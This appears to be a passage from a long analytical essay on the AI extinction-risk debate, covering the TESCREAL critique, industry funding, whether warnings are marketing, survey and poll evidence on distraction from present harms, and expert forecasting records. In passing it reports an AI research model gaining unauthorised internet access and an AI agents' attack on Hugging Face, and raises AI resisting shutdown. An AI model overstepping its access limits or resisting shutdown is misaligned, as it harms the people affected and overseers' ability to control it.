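Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the race to build AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Jaiswal (2025), in DAIR's introduction to their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their distinction between two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Supporters of the second, in which Gebru and Torres include transhumanism, hope to do so with genetic engineering and other technology. In their view, utopia and extinction are two parts of the same story, in which a small group controls everybody's future. They argue that talk of safety helps that group avoid answering for the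 harm its products do now.

The claimed descent from eugenics is partly accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading eugenicist. It is harder to see how this history bears on whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Sociologists routinely use the statistical method of correlation, though Francis Galton, who invented it, also coined the word "eugenics".

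Brennan, writing in a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley no longer notice. For instance, Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, however, notes that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

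Brennan's best point is that the real disagreement is factual. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years doesn't need a theory about trillions of future people to object to it. Torres, too, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

Treating the seven as a single camp can also lead to plain mistakes about who promotes the claim. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is among that agenda's loudest opponents, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

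### Money and networks

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, links the academic study of existential risk to money from the technology sector, which flowed into the field in the first two decades of this century. The connection is real, but people worried about AI also funded AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Wealthy donors who already feared AI later became early investors in Anthropic. These people seem to have held the belief before they had a financial interest in it. They now have both, however, and someone who owns shares in a safety-minded AI company has reason to keep believing that the world needs one.

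### Surveillance capitalism and Habermas

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the extinction claim works mainly as an ideological distraction from the growing power of companies that profit by collecting data on people's behaviour and selling predictions of it. El Louadi draws on Shoshana Zuboff's theory of this economic order, which she calls surveillance capitalism. A table in the paper separates observed risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated computing power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and marks the speculative risks "none observed". El Louadi also says that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical.

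They should, a little. But for most of those sixty years no computer could have improved another computer's design, so we could learn little from the fact that none did. The table has also become outdated since November 2025. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. That speedup is not an explosion, but "none observed" no longer describes the early stages.

Another difficulty with explaining a belief by its function is that a group can benefit from a belief without having caused it to spread. El Louadi shows that the claim could serve powerful companies, but showing that it spread because it served them would take evidence that somebody spread it for that purpose. Zuboff's theory is also an awkward basis for this argument, since critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow have accused her of believing what technology companies tell advertisers about their ability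 to persuade people.

Other critics apply a test from the social theorist Jürgen Habermas. He held that a person who asserts something in good faith implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right to say in the circumstances. On truth, these critics argue that intelligence comes from living in a body among other people, so a machine can't have it. On sincerity, they point out that the executives who warn about AGI stand to profit from it, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive was calling for regulation. On rightness, they object that a few rich Western countries are setting the terms for everybody.

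The lobbying is good evidence of a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. Habermas's scheme is useful, though, because it separates sincerity from truth. Hubinger could be entirely sincere and still be wrong, just as an insincere speaker can say something true.

### What a motive can prove

If people who promote the extinction claim benefit from being believed, that is a good reason to check the claim against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a belief by its origin the genetic fallacy.

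Still, most people can't check the technical arguments about AI for themselves and have to rely on testimony, and there motive matters a great deal. How much it matters depends on whether the speaker would have given the same warning anyway:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Someone might start out thinking extinction has a 5% chance. A warning from an independent expert who would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't, multiplies the odds by six and raises the estimate to about 24%. A warning from a pure salesman, who warns 90% of the time in either case, leaves the estimate at 5%.

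Even proof that a warning was marketing would only return people to their earlier estimate of the danger, not reduce that estimate to zero. For the warning to count against the danger, companies would have to be more likely to warn when the danger was imaginary than when it was real. That can happen. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, and a company might likewise advertise a glamorous hazard while hiding a dull one. OpenAI's published reports on its agents' attack on Hugging Face don't fit this pattern very well, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence leave it possible.

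Sceptics' interests are also a reason to discount their claims. A think tank that opposes regulation has an incentive to conclude that the danger is exaggerated, as does a scholar whose grants and reputation depend on studying AI's present harms.

### How to tell marketing from belief

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the "corporate PR stunt" story is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades before these companies existed, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Turing raised them in 1951 and Good in 1965, and neither had a product to sell. This history shows that the companies did not invent the claim. It does less to explain why they repeat it, since companies can use an old idea in their marketing, and Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

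Commercial motives are harder to attribute to people who warn about extinction from outside the AI companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped the condition.) Bengio has spent most of his career at a university. Such people can still gain fame, book contracts or jobs in advocacy, but they don't share the companies' commercial motive. Their views also aren't fully independent, because many of them read the same books and forums.

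The content of a statement can also help in judging the motive behind it. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, lists the reasons to distrust AI companies on this subject: they could be marketing, shifting blame or trying to capture their regulators. An advertisement would say that the product is immensely powerful and that the company can handle it. Hubinger said that the product is immensely powerful but denied that the company can handle it.

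Costs are better evidence than words. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If a company spent $10 billion a year on computers for such work, eleven idle days would waste about

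$10 billion × 11/365 ≈ $300 million

less whatever it could save by giving the machines other jobs. That would be a very expensive publicity stunt. But a company would also pause to avoid a lawsuit or a second break-in, so the pauses show that OpenAI feared something, which need not have been extinction.

Political spending by the AI industry has supported both sides of the debate over regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future in 2025, with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Philanthropists have put hundreds of millions more into AI safety. If companies were using the extinction claim mainly to win rules that shut out small competitors, they should all be paying for such rules, but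 some of the largest sums have gone to preventing them.

The strongest evidence of why people promote the extinction claim would be what they say in private, and a little of this evidence exists. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is hard to read as marketing, and it matches Seymour's account almost exactly, since it presents the fear together with the reason to build. Private records like this can show that people meant what they said, but not whether they would have found the argument as convincing if it had implied that they should stay out of the business.

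## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

One of the most common objections to the extinction claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and action away from the harm AI does now. A warning can do this even when the people giving it are sincere. Researchers can partly test this distraction claim.

### Calo, Hanna and Bender, and the reply of May 2023

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark soon after the one-sentence statement of 2023 that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He thought most of the signatories were sincere. But he argued that AI already makes up facts, reproduces discrimination, extends surveillance and displaces workers, and that fixing any of these problems costs companies money, while worrying about a distant threat costs them very little. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white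 papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He accepted that society could in theory deal with both kinds of harm, but wrote that in practice "money and attention are finite".

His forecast about workshops now looks wrong, since OpenAI's pauses in training this year cost far more than a workshop. His point about finite money and attention doesn't depend on that forecast.

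Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender worry more about the effect on regulators. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, they list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. They accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscience that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their claim that language models cannot reason is now dated, but that does not make harms such as wrongful arrest any less serious.

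In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that signatories who think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres. If the signatories instead think the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, then the harms already under way are more urgent. They also expected people using AI recklessly or maliciously to cause serious harm well before a rogue AI could. They wanted to keep extreme risks in the conversation without letting them dominate it, and they asked whether there is, anywhere, "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

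The dilemma leaves out dangers that are some years away but take years to prepare for. A town that expects a flood in ten years and needs eight to build a sea wall should start soon, even if its roads need mending today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a similar editorial in *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. That is a good reason to give the risk of extinction some attention, but it doesn't show how much.

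These critics worry that public attention, research money and lawmakers' time will run short. Extinction warnings could use up one of these without affecting the others.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

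Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

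The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines, in points on the rating scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four would look significant by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the table uses their P-values adjusted for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
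| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
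| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi found that the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but found no consistent evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms. In the third study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result suggests that extinction warnings do distract from present harms. In the second study, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger third study found a small rise. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop of 0.42 unlikely among the Americans it sampled. Half the people in the second study were British, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

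Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include human extinction. Perhaps they rated all serious harms near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate extinction higher.

### What a single exposure leaves out

Reading five headlines once, in a paid survey, is very different from reading about extinction every week for three years. A bigger problem is that the control group read no headlines, so the experiments compare extinction coverage with no coverage. An editor with one AI reporter has to choose whether the reporter spends the day on a doomsday story or on a wrongful arrest.

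Ratings also don't make people choose between dangers. A respondent can give every danger nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two studies, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but they judge the distraction claim on ratings alone.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

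The closest thing to a follow-up seems to be *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which measured how views of existential risk shifted among the audience at a Harvard book talk in March. A test for distraction would also have to measure concern about present harms, and include people who hadn't chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

### Polls after the September warnings

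Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was close to a natural experiment because it exposed an enormous audience to the extinction claim within days. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. That figure should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced everyday worries.

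People also seem able to worry about both at once. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from the same month, in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

Over a longer period, both kinds of concern have grown, though unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023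 level.

The split between liberals and conservatives allows a check. If fear of extinction crowded out concern for workers, Democrats should now care less about protecting workers than Republicans do, but Labow found that similar shares of both parties call protecting them a high priority. The check is rough because it compares different polls, and "liberal" and "Democrat" aren't the same thing.

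Many people who expect extinction don't give it much attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not rank AI in their top two. A belief that people give so little priority probably isn't displacing much concern about present harms. The 6% is also discouraging for Calo, Hanna and Bender, since it covers every worry about AI, including theirs.

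In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that the public wants slower development but not a halt. These results suggest that most Americans would not vote to build superintelligence at the companies' present speed, though neither directly measures opinion on superintelligence.

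### Research money and separate camps

Budget shares can mislead because the share spent on present harms can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million of its $10 million AI budget on present harms. It then raises the budget to $15 million, spending $6 million on extinction risk and the rest on present harms. The share for present harms falls from 80% to 60%, but the amount rises to $9 million. To show that extinction warnings diverted money from present harms, a critic would need evidence that the foundation would otherwise have spent the new money on them.

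Nobody seems to have such evidence, and public figures suggest that funding has grown on both sides. Philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. In 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed more than $200 million to AI that serves the public interest, and in October 2025 a coalition that MacArthur helped lead announced $500 million over five years. These sums are small compared with the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI in 2023, a figure Swoboda and colleagues take from the AI Index. If work on discrimination is short of money, that money is more likely to be with the companies building AI products than with the people worried about extinction.

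Studies of who works with whom offer indirect evidence on this question. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one category, which Roytburg and Miller call a schism.

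Some of the study's other results make the divide between safety and ethics look milder. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, but that figure is still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration is unrelated to safety or ethics. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields.

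Even a complete split between the two camps wouldn't show that one had taken the other's money, since both could be well funded. The nearly equal number of papers is more informative, and shows no sign that safety research has crowded ethics research out of these conferences. But the safety category includes technical work on robustness and security, most of it unrelated to extinction. Papers also cost very different amounts to produce, so equal counts don't imply equal budgets.

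### What lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

Mueller agrees with Hanna and Bender on this version of the claim, since he also thinks that belief in AGI distorts regulation. The evidence up to 2024 was against them. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes that year and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

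In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. The act gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. That autumn California passed laws on both catastrophic risks and present harms. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature passed them in the same session, so at least in California, a law on present harms didn't have to wait for one on catastrophic risks.

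Other governments did retreat from protections against present harms. Colorado postponed its law against AI discrimination in hiring, lending and housing from February to June 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, though the Act's duties for the most capable general models had applied since August. The arguments for delay, most of them made by business groups, were about cost, competitiveness and unfinished technical standards, so the dates alone don't show that extinction warnings were a distraction. Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 ended measures against both kinds of harm.

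The critics' best example is the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announce that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how a change like this could do damage. If officials define AI safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, they will consult only experts on catastrophe and leave out people who understand present harms. Companies can then talk about safety while resisting costly rules. The institute didn't give up present harms entirely, since the same announcement created a team to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Still, a single decision about its remit ended its work on bias, and no survey of the public would have detected that change.

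### What the argument has to show

Swoboda and colleagues present the distraction claim as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

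Most of the effects fail at least one of these tests. The success of ChatGPT explains the surge in investment more simply than extinction warnings do. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates over tobacco and energy, where they used their position to play down dangers. Companies also worry about immediate embarrassments, as when Google took Gemini's image generation offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data helps reduce discrimination but may do nothing to prevent extinction.

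Their standard of proof is reasonable but very hard to meet, because nobody can observe what laws a legislature would have passed if it had never heard warnings about extinction. The same standard applies to their own suggestion that extinction talk increases attention to other risks. For this they cite one analysis from 2023, whose evidence they call "suggestive".

Proving that extinction warnings distract from present harms would not change the probability of extinction, and the strength of the complaint depends on that probability. People accept the distraction of fire drills because buildings do burn. Moving a tenth of a regulator's staff onto extinction risk is reasonable if the chance of extinction is 5%, but even one salary is too much if the chance is one in a billion. Critics therefore need a separate reason to think the danger is remote. Calo offered one in 2023, when he saw "no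 obvious path" from the models of the time to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every attempt to contain it.

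## The forecasting record of technologists and their critics

Calo wrote in 2023 that he saw no obvious path to a hostile AI. Later events can test his judgement about the technology and those of the people he was criticising. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. His October follow-up, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, disputes the assumption that whoever builds a technology knows best what it will do.

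Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but objects that interviewers treated them as authorities. He thinks hopeful forecasts get just as little scrutiny. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has predicted that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says this prediction leaves drug developers staring into the distance. The forecast isn't due yet, so it can't be used to judge anyone's forecasting record.

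Testing whether "most" predictions failed requires listing the predictions before knowing the outcomes. It also helps to separate forecasts of what machines will be able to do from forecasts of what society will do with them, because Mueller's charge is about the second kind.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists rested on two forecasts, that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals would then need fewer of them. Ten years later, software matches specialists at spotting many particular conditions on a scan, so the first forecast was partly right. The second was badly wrong. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic employed more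 than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Driverless cars are a less clear-cut case. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, and began a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. The main obstacle was inadequate software rather than regulation, so here a technologist was wrong about what the technology would be able to do.

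The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the opposite mistake. In a 2004 book, they used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something they could hardly imagine a computer doing. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary.

Some forecasters don't fit either camp. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was a founder of AI, but he had trained as a political scientist and later won the Nobel prize in economics.

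Examples picked after the event can't show whether technologists or their critics predict better, because Ball could add many more failures by technologists and his opponents could reply with as many by critics.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by fixing its questions in advance. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the other 89 were experts, mainly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their answers. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are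 now known.

On one forecasting question, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The usual way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. The superforecasters' score on this question was

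(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

and the experts' was about 0.84. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A single question can't show who forecasts better, even when the result looks as damning as this one. An event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries. When it does, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95, which is much worse than the 0 scored by someone who was certain it would happen. Over 43 such questions, of which one comes true, a forecaster who always says 2.3% averages about 0.02, while one who is always certain of the event averages about 0.98.

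The tournament had three more questions about how AI would score on standard tests. Across all four, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but they are not independent, because the same unexpected improvement in language models caused them all. Over the full 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change.

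So Ball is right that AI experts often predict badly, but in this tournament they underestimated AI. Later forecasts did too. The AI researchers who answered a large survey in October 2023 thought AI would probably take more than ten years to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered a similar question in August and September 2025. According to Bazir, they gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. It happened within about a year. Williams counts two solved in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis.

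AI progress has surprised company staff too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, one signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions. The heads of the companies, however, tend to forecast faster change than most experts do, so Ball's criticism applies more to them than to their field as a whole.

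### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and the critics' claims

The enthusiasts' best-known success is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and long before AI 2027. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo expected developers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and AI assistants to become a normal part of life. He sometimes underestimated what AI would be able to do. He predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players by late 2022.

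His social forecasts look weaker. He imagined an internet divided into territories, each with its own censorship and AI-written propaganda. People do live in separate information worlds, and the Chinese internet was already walled off, but the internet in the West has not divided so completely. Mueller would predict roughly this pattern of good judgement about machines and poorer judgement about people. However, this is a single scenario, and few people would be discussing it if it had failed.

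Several prominent critics did worse at forecasting what AI would be able to do. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Language models soon handled such sentences without trouble. Mueller's statements about what machines can't do, and Brookings' about AI research, became outdated almost as quickly. Marcus deserves some credit for also insisting that these systems would keep stating falsehoods with confidence, which they still do.

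Claims like these need dates to be compared fairly. One success permanently disproves the claim that AI can't do something, but a prediction that AI will do it soon can be wrong several times before the event happens. Musk's forecast of robotaxis in 2020 should count as wrong even though robotaxis now exist. Likewise, a critic who said in 2022 that models would still invent facts in 2024 should be counted as correct.

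### What AI researchers answer about extinction

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that few people who knew the field well thought AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. Of these, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni regarded 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted both groups as unworried.

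Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat, and that Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", was worried. They also noted that the survey Etzioni was attacking, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had included a question about harm. That survey went to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, including the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

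Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant date doesn't imply safety. But only 29 of the hundred people surveyed replied, and "bad" covers far more than extinction. Neither survey could show what the field as a whole thought about the extinction claim.

The most often quoted figure now comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, first published in January 2024. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. In one version of the question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so the common headline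 that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity overstates what they said.

Because 85% of the people invited didn't respond, the results might overrepresent worried researchers. Scientific American criticized the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. A comparable survey in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

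This is a good answer to the charge of bias. But if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably isn't based on much thought.

The answers are also inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked a separate random group how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI could cause either outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The dates were inconsistent too. Respondents expected an even chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 of machines that could do every occupation. Grace and colleagues concede much of Mueller's point when they say that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and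 expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's future.

Other surveys asked different questions of different people:

| Who answered | Year | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | 2019 | Long-run effect "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming human-level AI | 2% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
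| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The 2019 row comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022). Of the 2,652 researchers contacted, 524 (20%) responded.

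The panel in the last row provides the newest risk figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its answers from May and June 2026. "Rapid" progress means that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the "slow" case it is still only a capable assistant. The question is about a disaster that could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive, not about extinction.

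Estimates depend at least as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard talk gave a median of about 50% before the talk began.

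Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey published in November in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

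### Do economists and computer scientists disagree?

If Mueller is right, people who study society should forecast differently from people who build machines. The best available check is the panel just mentioned. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The 2025 wave on science included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 from policy think tanks. In the panel's early waves, the differences between such groups were statistically small, but individuals differed widely. The most optimistic quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% on average, and the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%.

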